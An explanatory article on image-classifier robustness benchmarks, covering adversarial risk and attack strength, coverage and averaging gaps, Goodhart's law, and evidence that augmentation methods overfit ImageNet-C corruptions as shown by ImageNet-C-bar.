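# Robustness benchmarks and the worst cases they miss

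## What a robustness score measures and what it leaves out

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system keeps working on inputs that are corrupted, shifted or chosen by an opponent. A robustness benchmark tests a system on a fixed set of corruptions or attacks, and the score is the share of inputs it still gets right. People use the score to rank systems, and before long they build systems to rank well. No benchmark can include every kind of blur and every attack an opponent might think of, so a system can rise in the ranking even if its worst failures are on inputs the benchmark doesn't include.

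An image classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset widely used in this research, sorts small colour photographs into ten classes such as trucks, frogs and ships. A corruption is a change to an input that nobody chose in order to fool a particular model, such as blur or camera noise in a picture of a truck. An attack is a procedure that searches for inputs on which a particular model fails. The usual kind relies on gradients, which measure how much the classifier's error would grow if each pixel got slightly brighter or darker. The attacker shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the error, pulls back any pixel that has strayed too far from the original, and repeats. If the attack works, the classifier labels the picture a frog even though it still looks like a truck to a person.

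A threat model states what an attacker may change and by how much, what they may know, and what resources they may use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist that every defence come with one, because no defence can withstand an attacker with no limits, who could tamper with the network's weights or replace a picture of a truck with a picture of a frog. In the usual threat model for CIFAR-10, the attacker wants any wrong answer, knows everything about the classifier and may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

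The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on pictures altered by an attack so that it learns to withstand them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this method to train a network that classified 46% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This is the network's robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy has since improved but is still not good. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 27% to 64% for the robust classifiers it compares, under AutoAttack with the 8-step limit, against 82% to 94% on untouched pictures. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes as the de facto standard.

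### From expected risk to the published number

Write $m_\theta$ for a classifier with parameters $\theta$, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label and $D$ for the distribution that pictures and labels come from. A loss function $\ell$ gives a high number for a bad answer. Ordinary training aims at low expected risk, which is the average loss on pictures as they come:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\ell(m_\theta(x),y)$$

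If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. It is easy to estimate by counting the model's mistakes on pictures it has never seen. But rare failures barely change an average. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. Those odds don't apply to an opponent who deliberately searches for a failure.

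Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, therefore work with adversarial risk, the expected loss at the worst input within a permitted neighbourhood:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\ell(m_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

The neighbourhood $N_\epsilon(x)$ contains the permitted pictures within distance $\epsilon$ of the original. In the running example, those are the pictures in which every pixel is within 8 steps of the same pixel in the original truck picture. The symbol $\sup$ stands for the highest loss in that neighbourhood. $L(\theta)$ is still an average over the original pictures, but it now uses this highest loss for each one. Adversarial training searches for parameters that make $L(\theta)$ small.

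The trouble is that nobody can usually compute $L(\theta)$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker who may move each by up to 8 steps either way has as many as $17^{3072}$ pictures to choose from, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. So researchers pick an attack, $f$, and report the loss at whatever input it finds:

$$\hat L(\theta,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\ell\big(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),y\big)$$

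Uesato and colleagues call this the surrogate adversarial risk. With the 0-or-1 loss, $1-\hat L$ is the robust accuracy that papers report.

The surrogate cannot exceed the true risk, and it may understate it. The attack returns a picture in the neighbourhood, and the loss at that picture cannot exceed the highest loss there. This holds for every original picture, so it holds for the average. Testing more pictures reduces the scatter of ordinary test error around the true error rate, but it does not correct the surrogate's understatement, because an attack that misses a certain kind of failure will keep missing it however many pictures it gets.

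The difference between the two quantities is what Uesato and colleagues call the model's obscurity to the attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f)$$

Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 pictures. For 70 of them, some permitted change causes a mistake, but the attack finds such a change for only 45. The published robust accuracy is 55%, the true figure is 30%, and the obscurity is the difference, 0.25. In practice, nobody knows the true figure or the obscurity, but researchers can find a lower bound on the obscurity by running a better attack. If a second attack fools the classifier on 60 of the pictures, the obscurity to the first attack is at least 0.15.

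A high score can therefore mean either that the classifier has few bad inputs or that it has many and the attack cannot find them, and the score alone does not show which. The second case arises easily, often by accident. For example, replacing the classifier's graded probabilities with a flat yes or no removes none of the bad inputs, but it destroys the gradients that the attacker was following. Researchers call this gradient masking. Uesato and colleagues suspected that several published defences hid bad inputs from attacks in some way, and stronger attacks brought the accuracy of those defences to near zero.

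Adversarial training has a similar problem, because in practice it minimises the surrogate for one chosen attack $f$. Carlini and colleagues warn against using only that attack in the final test, even if it was the strongest known before training. It probably no longer is, because training has tuned the defence against it in particular.

### Search, coverage and averaging

A score can mislead in three ways, and the literature has no settled names for them, so plain ones will have to do.

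The search gap, which obscurity measures, consists of failures inside the stated threat model that the test's attack did not find. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) addresses this gap by testing attacks instead of defences. Its benchmark, AttackBench, rates attacks on how reliably they find the smallest change that fools a model within a limited number of queries. That helps researchers choose a better $f$, though stronger attacks may remain undiscovered.

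The coverage gap consists of the kinds of failure that the benchmark's threat model or list leaves out. Tilting the truck by a few degrees changes many pixels by more than 8 steps, so the tilted picture lies outside $N_\epsilon(x)$ and does not contribute to $L(\theta)$. Even if the obscurity were zero, the classifier could still fail on every tilted truck. Carlini and colleagues hold that such an attack does not break a defence whose designers never promised to resist it, but they still consider the finding valuable because it suggests that the defence may be of limited use in practice.

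Making a classifier more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for a toy task in which each input has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that each lean slightly towards it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands a small change to every feature, but fails if the strong feature changes a lot. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands one large change, but a tiny shift in all of them flips its answer. For certain limits on the size of each kind of change, no classifier can get its average error across the two below 50%, which is what it would score by always giving the same answer. The trade-off was milder for real images, where training a classifier against several kinds of attack together usually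 raised its error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against one kind alone.

A benchmark can also miss failures that occur without an adversary. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that scores on synthetic shifts, where a program alters the pixels, were at most weakly predictive of robustness to shifts that arise in real photographs.

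The averaging gap consists of failures on one attack or corruption that a mean over several hides. Some benchmarks take a mean on purpose. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the ImageNet-C corruption test, define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions $c$ from a set $C$:

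$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(m_\theta(c(x))=y)\big]$$

For weather and cheap cameras this is reasonable. Fog does not pick the classifier it will do most harm to, and if the mix of corruptions roughly matches the mix in the world, the mean is a fair forecast of average performance. An opponent does pick. Tramèr and Boneh write down both versions for $n$ kinds of permitted change, $S_1$ to $S_n$, where $\mathcal{R}(S)$ is the error rate when the attacker may use any change in $S$:

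$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{R}(S_i),\qquad \mathcal{R}^{\text{max}}=\mathcal{R}\Big(\bigcup_{i} S_i\Big)$$

The error rate under the worst change for each picture is never lower than the average error rate across the kinds of change. An attacker who can choose any kind of change for each picture does at least as well as one limited to any single kind, and so at least as well as the average of them.

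Obscurity does not include the coverage gap or the averaging gap. The definition of $L(\theta)$ already fixes the neighbourhood, and the averaging over attacks happens after each attack has produced its own $\hat L$. Both gaps still matter for how people use scores. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the robustness literature, lists eight assumptions that the literature relies on but never explicitly validates. The first is that a fixed attack suite represents safety, and the second is that average robustness approximates worst-case safety.

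### Choosing between two defences

In this invented example, a company must choose between two defences, and the choice depends heavily on how the test results are summarised. Its developers have tuned against attacks A and B. Attack C is held out, meaning that the testers withheld it from training and tuning and ran it only at the end. The figures are robust accuracy.

| | A (known) | B (known) | C (withheld) | Mean of A and B | Mean of all three | Worst of all three |
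|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 80% | 80% | 10% | 80% | 56.7% | 10% |
| Defence 2 | 65% | 65% | 50% | 65% | 60% | 50% |

Defence 1 leads by 15 points on the known mean, so a buyer who goes by that measure chooses it. Defence 2 leads on the mean of all three, but only by 3.3 points, which a buyer might well ignore. On the worst of all three, defence 2 leads by 40 points.

The middle result is also fragile. Suppose the testers add another known attack that is nearly a copy of A, and defence 1 again scores 80% and defence 2 65%. The mean of the four scores is then 62.5% for defence 1 and 61.25% for defence 2, so defence 1 ranks first again, although neither defence has changed. Carlini and colleagues say that applying many nearly identical attacks is not useful, and when scores are averaged, it can also change the ranking.

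Which gap the company has depends on attack C. If C stays within the threat model, defence 1's failure against it shows a search gap. If the threat model covers only small pixel changes and C tilts the pictures, the failure shows a coverage gap. The averaging gap appears once C is in the table and somebody reports the average, 56.7%.

Even the last column can overstate how robust both defences are, because it makes the opponent use one attack on the whole test set. A real opponent can choose a different attack for each picture, and Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring that way. The table doesn't give enough information to calculate that score. Defence 2 fails on 35%, 35% and 50% of the pictures under the three attacks, and if those groups overlap as little as possible, they cover the whole test set. Its score against an opponent who chooses an attack for each picture could therefore be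 anywhere from 0% to 50%. For defence 1, the range is 0% to 10%. Defence 2 is probably the better choice, but these figures don't prove it.

### Goodhart's law and how to test for it

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody starts using it as a means of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark before the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The best-known version comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), in which Strathern discussed the auditing of British universities and observed that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target.

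Goodhart's law is too loose to test as a slogan. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give a more precise version, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Here the goal is real robustness and the proxy is the benchmark score. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways the collapse can happen, and all four apply to robustness scores, though to different degrees.

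Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and the only unavoidable one. If the proxy equals the goal plus noise, picking the highest score also picks for noise. Part of the top entry's margin on any robustness leaderboard comes from luck or from some quirk of the listed attacks, so its score is likely to overstate its robustness, though the ranking can still be informative.

In extremal Goodhart, selection produces systems for which the usual relationship between a score and what it is meant to measure no longer holds. Surviving a gradient attack may be a decent sign that an ordinary classifier has few bad inputs, but masked gradients become a much more likely explanation when people have selected very hard for classifiers that survive such attacks.

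Causal Goodhart involves an intervention, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which affects the measure without improving learning. Training on the same corruptions used in the test is less extreme, since the model does learn to handle them, but it raises the score directly and may not make the model more robust to anything else. This is probably the most worrying variant for benchmarks with a published list of corruptions.

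Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure, such as a competitor who wants first place more than a robust system. An outside attacker who looks up the benchmark and then uses an attack it doesn't include is also an opponent, but mostly isn't an example of adversarial Goodhart, because the attacker exploits an existing gap without changing what the score means.

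The same distinction between an incomplete benchmark and a Goodhart effect applies to benchmarks generally. A benchmark without tilted pictures was incomplete when it was published, before anyone had trained for it. Classifiers may fail on tilted trucks simply because hardly any classifier can recognise them, which would not be a Goodhart effect. In a Goodhart effect, the score at first correlates with real robustness, and the correlation weakens because people optimise for the score.

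Both faults can make a system with a fine score fail on a new test. They can be told apart by comparing how much systems fitted to the score lose on new tests with how much other systems lose. If both groups lose about the same amount, the old benchmark was too narrow or the new test is harder. If the fitted systems lose more, the fitting is the likely cause. In the invented case, defence 1 drops by 70 points between the known attacks and C, and defence 2 drops by 15. If defence 1 is the same network as defence 2 after longer tuning against A and B, its larger drop is a severe Goodhart effect. If the two are unrelated designs, the figures show only that A and B were a poor guide to C.

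A good precedent for this comparison had the opposite result. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger picture collection, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could, without corruptions or attacks. They split any drop in accuracy into three parts: an adaptivity gap, from tuning on the old test; a distribution gap, from differences between the old and new pictures; and a generalization gap, from random sampling. Separating the first two requires comparing many models. Later models come out of more rounds of tuning on the same test, so their accuracy should drop more if tuning is the cause.

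Every model lost accuracy on the new tests, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the later, higher-scoring models lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one that had started at 93.0% fell to 84.9%. Across all the models, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. A Goodhart effect would have made the gains smaller on the new tests. Recht and colleagues attributed the drops to slightly harder pictures, and they had evidence that small choices in selecting pictures affect accuracy. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test that differed in how readily crowd workers had matched each picture to its label, and average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original test to 2.1 points above it.

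Fitting to the test data does sometimes inflate a score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its score on the public leaderboard. The team placed first on that leaderboard but eighth on the final one. Its curve had a sharp peak on the public test data and no matching peak on the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that Kaggle keeps a second, private test set to guard against this kind of fitting. Few robustness benchmarks have had anything like it from the start.

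Drops in accuracy are hard to compare directly because fitted systems usually start with higher accuracy and so can lose more. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* accounts for this by plotting accuracy on the new test against accuracy on the old one for many models, drawing a trend line, and checking whether a given system lies above or below it. A system harmed by fitting should lie below the line.

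A system that loses more on a new test can also still end up ahead. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very large amount. Suppose a system fitted to a benchmark falls from 80% to 40% on a new test, and an unfitted one falls from 50% to 30%. The fitted system loses twice as much but still scores higher, so its original score was inflated but the fitting still helped. If it had fallen to 30%, the fitting would have gained nothing on that test, and if it had fallen to 10%, the fitting would have done harm.

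A negative result doesn't completely clear a benchmark either. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning on a test set might lower every model's accuracy on new images by about the same amount. Later models would then show no extra loss, and the comparison would miss the effect. Ruling that out would take new images from exactly the same distribution as the originals, such as a second test set that the original collectors had split off at random and kept hidden for years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

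## ImageNet-C and the image corruptions it did not include

Recht and colleagues found no sign that years of tuning had made the ordinary ImageNet test less reliable. ImageNet-C, which tests models on corrupted versions of the same images, proved less reliable. Within two years of its publication, researchers had found training methods that sharply improved scores on it, but much of the improvement disappeared when models were tested on different corruptions.

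Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Three add random noise to the pixels (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise). Four blur the picture, as a badly focused lens, frosted glass, a moving camera or a fast zoom would. Snow, frost, fog and brightness imitate weather and daylight. The other four, grouped as "digital", are contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Every corruption comes in five severities, so each picture has 75 corrupted versions. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses ImageNet-C to test ways of steering a vision model's internal representations, leaves out the highest severity, 5, because the damage often hides the object.

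The score starts with the corruption error of a network $f$ on a corruption $c$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

$E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions, such as fog, are harder than others, such as brightness, and dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a 2012 network used only as a baseline, adjusts for this. If AlexNet's five error rates on fog added up to 350% and a new network's added up to 210%, the new network's corruption error on fog would be 60%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and lower is better.

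ResNet-50, the network that most of this research uses, scored 76.7, the mean of corruption errors that ranged from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. It beat AlexNet mostly because it is a better classifier in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score that first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures, and ResNet-50 scored 105 on it, slightly worse than AlexNet.

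Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the test to measure how well networks handle corruptions they were not trained on, so they discouraged training on the 15 in the benchmark and asked anyone who did so to report it. They allowed training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. For use during development, they supplied four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and colour saturation.

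### Data augmentation and the ban on test corruptions

The methods that did best on ImageNet-C mostly relied on data augmentation, which means training a network on altered copies of its pictures. AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) puts each training picture through three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of tones. It blends the three results with random weights, then blends that mixture with the original picture. An extra term in the loss penalises the network if its predictions for the original and for two such copies disagree. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. The 80.6 came from the paper's own training code and was somewhat worse than the original baseline of 76.7.

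To comply with the ban on test corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that might overlap with ImageNet-C: contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out part of the picture. They also used no noise or blur. Before comparing a rival method with their own, they replaced its Gaussian noise with uniform noise because ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise.

The rival method, Patch Gaussian, adds Gaussian noise to a randomly placed square of the image. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) chose its settings by testing models on Gaussian noise of six strengths. They argued that this kept them from overfitting to the benchmark, but Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions. On a version of the test without extra JPEG compression, Patch Gaussian cut ResNet-50's mean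 corruption error (mCE) by 12.8% relative to the baseline, but by only 3.1% when the noise corruptions were excluded. On the compressed images that most people use, it cut mCE by 3.9 points with the noise corruptions and 2.7 without them, so the gain was smaller but a larger share of it remained. They also tried to remove operations that overlapped with the corruptions from AutoAugment, a learned collection of augmentations, but called the process "imperfect" because some of the remaining operations might still be correlated with the corruptions.

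DeepAugment, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), lowered the score much further. It passes each training picture through a network that normally compresses or sharpens images, but whose weights and internal signals have been randomly damaged, so the picture comes out recognisable but strangely distorted. DeepAugment alone lowered ResNet-50's score from 76.7 to 60.4, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.6. A larger network scored 44.5 with both methods, and 51.7 when it was instead pretrained on about 1,000 times as much labelled data. Again, neither method used any of the 15 corruptions.

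Earlier experiments gave the best reason to think that excluding the exact test corruptions from training was enough for a fair test. Networks trained on one kind of distortion failed on others, and even training on one type of blur did not carry over well to other blurs. If networks only memorise the distortions they are trained on, a network that was not trained on motion blur has no unfair advantage on it.

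But a network can follow the rule against training on the 15 test corruptions and still, in effect, train for some of them. One network in *The Many Faces of Robustness* trained on speckle noise, which is one of the four extra corruptions. Its mCE fell from 76.7 to 68.3, a gain of 8.4 points. Most of the gain came from Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which make up a fifth of the test. Their corruption errors fell by 29, 35 and 28 points, and since each counts for a fifteenth of the mean, they account for about 6.1 of the 8.4 points. The average gain on the other 12 corruptions was about 3 points.

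### Measuring how close training comes to the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) began *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* with a similar case. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of augmentation, and tested them on motion blur, which none of them had seen in training. The networks trained with geometric operations, such as shifting the picture, still did much better than a network trained on clean pictures, while those trained with colour operations did no better. This is probably because the training method, borrowed from AugMix, overlays several altered copies of a picture, and a few overlaid shifted copies look like a blur.

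To study this beyond one example, they needed a way of measuring how similar two image transforms are. Comparing pixels would not do, because two noise patterns can look the same to a person and differ at every pixel. They instead took a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation and used its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the network makes its final decision. Write $\hat f(x)$ for that list when the input is picture $x$. A transform $t$ then gets its own list:

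$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathbb{D}_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

They ran 100 training pictures and their transformed versions through the network, subtracted one list of numbers from the other for each picture, and averaged the differences. The average describes what the transform does to pictures in general. Two transforms count as similar if the straight-line distance between their averages is small.

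An augmentation scheme is a distribution of transforms, and so is a corruption, since every fog cloud or noise pattern is different. Mintun and colleagues showed that the distance between the averages of these two distributions is the wrong measure of how well a scheme prepares a network for a corruption. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training shrank, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. Networks can learn from rare examples, so a scheme that only occasionally produces something like the test corruption still prepares a network for it.

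They therefore used the distance from the corruption to the closest augmentation in a large sample, and called it the minimal sample distance:

$$\text{MSD}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\bar f_c\big\rVert$$

Here $A$ is a sample of 100,000 transforms drawn from the augmentation scheme, and $\bar f_c$ is the average of the lists $f$ over many random versions of the corruption $c$. For example, suppose the lists have only two numbers and a corruption's average is (4, 0). A scheme produces three transforms, at (4, 1), (−4, 1) and (0, 4). Their average is (0, 2), about 4.5 away from the corruption, so the scheme looks unrelated to the corruption by that measure. The minimal sample distance is 1, because the first transform nearly reproduces the corruption.

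The main experiment used the nine basic operations from AugMix, five geometric and four colour. A scheme can include any combination of them, which gives $2^9=512$ schemes. Mintun and colleagues compared each scheme's distance to every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, with the error of a network trained on that scheme. They measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if the schemes are in the same order by distance as by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

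The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suspect that their feature space represents brightness poorly because brightness already varies so much between pictures. When they measured the distances with a different network, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for 10 corruptions, and the same three had the lowest correlations.

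Some of the similarities are easy to see after the fact. Schemes that included solarising, which inserts bright pixels, came much closer to impulse noise, and schemes that included sideways shifts came closer to motion blur. Others would be hard to guess from the names, and nobody checking a training method for forbidden corruptions would have excluded Patch Gaussian for being close to frosted-glass blur. The two are probably close because the blur shuffles neighbouring pixels at random and so behaves like noise.

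A correlation across schemes could have some other cause, such as broad schemes being better for everything. Mintun and colleagues also compared transforms within a single scheme. They drew 100,000 transforms from AugMix, sorted them by closeness to the test corruptions, and trained networks on subsets. Training on only about 100 of the closest transforms beat training on the full set by around one point, while training on the most distant ones was about 5 points worse. Since all the transforms came from the same method, closeness itself seems to matter. The small gain from training only on close transforms also suggests that a broad scheme loses little by consisting mostly of other transforms.

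### Ten corruptions chosen for being different

If closeness explains the high scores, they should drop on corruptions that are far from the old ones. Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, checked that people could still make out the pictures, and selected 10 of the corruptions for a new test called ImageNet-C-bar, also written as ImageNet-C with a bar over the C.

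The more a corruption damages a picture, the further it tends to lie from everything else, so simply choosing the most distant corruptions would have produced a test that was harder for every network. Mintun and colleagues therefore considered only sets of 10 corruptions on which a baseline network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. They sampled 100,000 such sets, measured how far each lay from ImageNet-C, and kept the 10 corruptions that contributed most to the distance. For this step they did use the distance between averages, since they were comparing corruptions with each other. The selected corruptions include checkerboards that cover parts of the picture, concentric sine waves, sparkles, and the rippling distortion of light through water.

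They fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed, so they could not have picked corruptions to make a particular method perform badly. The corruptions are also not optimised against a model, unlike those in the ImageNet-UA benchmark.

The table gives results for ResNet-50. The errors are plain averages, not divided by AlexNet's errors, so they are not comparable with the mCE figures above. Stylized-ImageNet repaints training images in the style of artworks, and ANT trains on noise optimized to be difficult.

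| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Lead over baseline, ImageNet-C | Lead over baseline, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
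| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were tied on ImageNet-C, since their 0.1-point difference is well within the variation between training runs. On the new corruptions, AugMix kept 60% of its improvement and Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. The ImageNet-C scores therefore gave no basis for choosing between them, even though Patch Gaussian did 4.2 points worse on the new corruptions. The scores were more misleading for AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian, because Patch Gaussian led by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but trailed by 0.9 on the new corruptions.

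On CIFAR-10, AugMix's lead over the baseline also shrank, from 15.9 points to 11.1, and Patch Gaussian's shrank from 10.0 to 3.3. The bottom three rows of the table are slightly less reliable than the others because Mintun and colleagues used ready-made networks for them, with different training settings.

Even the new averages make some methods look more robust than they are. On one corruption, a speckled pattern called blue noise, AugMix cut the error from 68.6% to 43.2%, which accounts for almost half of its lead over the baseline. Blue noise resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues concede that its large measured distance may be a failure of their measure. On the two sparkle corruptions, no method beat the baseline by more than 2.4 points. Mintun and colleagues also recalculated the averages without blue noise and the checkerboard, on which AutoAugment did well. The baseline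 would have an error of 57.4%, AutoAugment 57.3%, Patch Gaussian 57.2% and AugMix 54.3%. This is no fairer a test than the original, because it removes corruptions after the results are known, but it shows how much an average over 10 corruptions depends on one or two of them.

### Whether the loss was a Goodhart effect

Calling this a Goodhart effect requires a comparison with systems that nobody had fitted to ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues tested five other networks whose robustness comes mainly from their architecture or training data. They couldn't use the ResNet-50 baseline because they had chosen the corruptions so that its error would stay the same.

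These five models did not consistently do worse on the new corruptions. A large network pretrained on Instagram pictures went from 38.1% error on ImageNet-C to 39.2% on the new corruptions, and one trained with the Noisy Student method went from 52.1% to 52.2%. The other three improved, with EfficientNet-B0 going from 55.7% to 53.4%, ResNeSt from 44.4% to 41.6%, and a small vision transformer from 44.5% to 41.1%. On average, the five models' error was about 1.5 points lower on the new corruptions, while error for the seven augmentation methods in the table was about 4.5 points higher.

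This is good evidence that the augmentation methods' scores had become inflated and that the new test is not harder in general. The Instagram network had the highest score on ImageNet-C and lost only 1.1 points on the new test, so a high score does not always lead to a large drop. The inflation was large enough to change which approach looked better. DeepAugment with AugMix beat the vision transformer by 3.5 points on the old corruptions but lost to it by 7.2 on the new ones.

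The control group has only five networks, and their architectures differ from those of the augmented ones. An architecture might happen to suit sparkles or sine waves for reasons unrelated to fitting. A cleaner comparison would use ResNet-50 throughout and vary only how hard its developers had worked on ImageNet-C. The differences among the augmentation methods do roughly support the fitting explanation. AutoAugment, tuned for accuracy on clean pictures, lost only 0.7 points, while Patch Gaussian, tuned on Gaussian noise, lost 7.3. But Stylized-ImageNet lost 3.4 points even though its painted pictures don't resemble any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mostly helps against fine-grained distortions, which are rarer in the new test, and they acknowledge that their distance measure doesn't cover every way of becoming robust.

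Researchers tried augmentations, and the ones that did well on ImageNet-C became the state of the art. Some of those did well because they resembled the benchmark's 15 corruptions, which could happen without anyone cheating. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is mostly causal Goodhart. The fitting still did some good, since every augmentation method also beat the baseline on the new corruptions.

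### Synthetic corruptions and real photographs

ImageNet-C-bar is also synthetic, so a network might do well on both sets of corruptions and still fail on ordinary bad photographs. Two groups of researchers studied this in 2020 and reached opposite conclusions.

Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, argued that robustness to synthetic corruptions is a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. They compared 204 ImageNet models by effective robustness, the number of accuracy points by which a model lies above the trend line for ordinary models, so that higher accuracy overall would not count as robustness. Among the models with special training, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set, which accounts for about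 6% of the variation. Taori and colleagues allowed that particular corruptions might predict particular natural shifts, but found none that did so consistently.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* argued for synthetic tests. Its researchers collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and compared networks' errors on them with their errors on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs. Every kind of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real photographs, and the networks ranked similarly on both. The researchers considered this, along with results on artistic pictures, a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks.

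The ranking of the methods carried over to real photographs better than the size of their gains did. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error from 65% to 45% on the synthetic blurs, but only from 58.7% to 51.7% on real blurry photographs, about a third as much. AugMix alone cut it by 11 points on the synthetic blurs and 4.3 on the real ones. Some of the difference may come from milder or different blur in the photographs, so it doesn't prove overfitting. Still, a 20-point gain on ImageNet-C is no reason to expect the same gain on photographs from a real camera.

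Other natural shifts gave mixed results. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects, DeepAugment with AugMix reduced ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues accept this result and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the combination. But when Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues trained networks on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones, the error roughly doubled regardless of augmentation, reaching 56.7% for the plain network, 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. Augmentation also made little difference on clothing photographs with changes of size, viewpoint and zoom.

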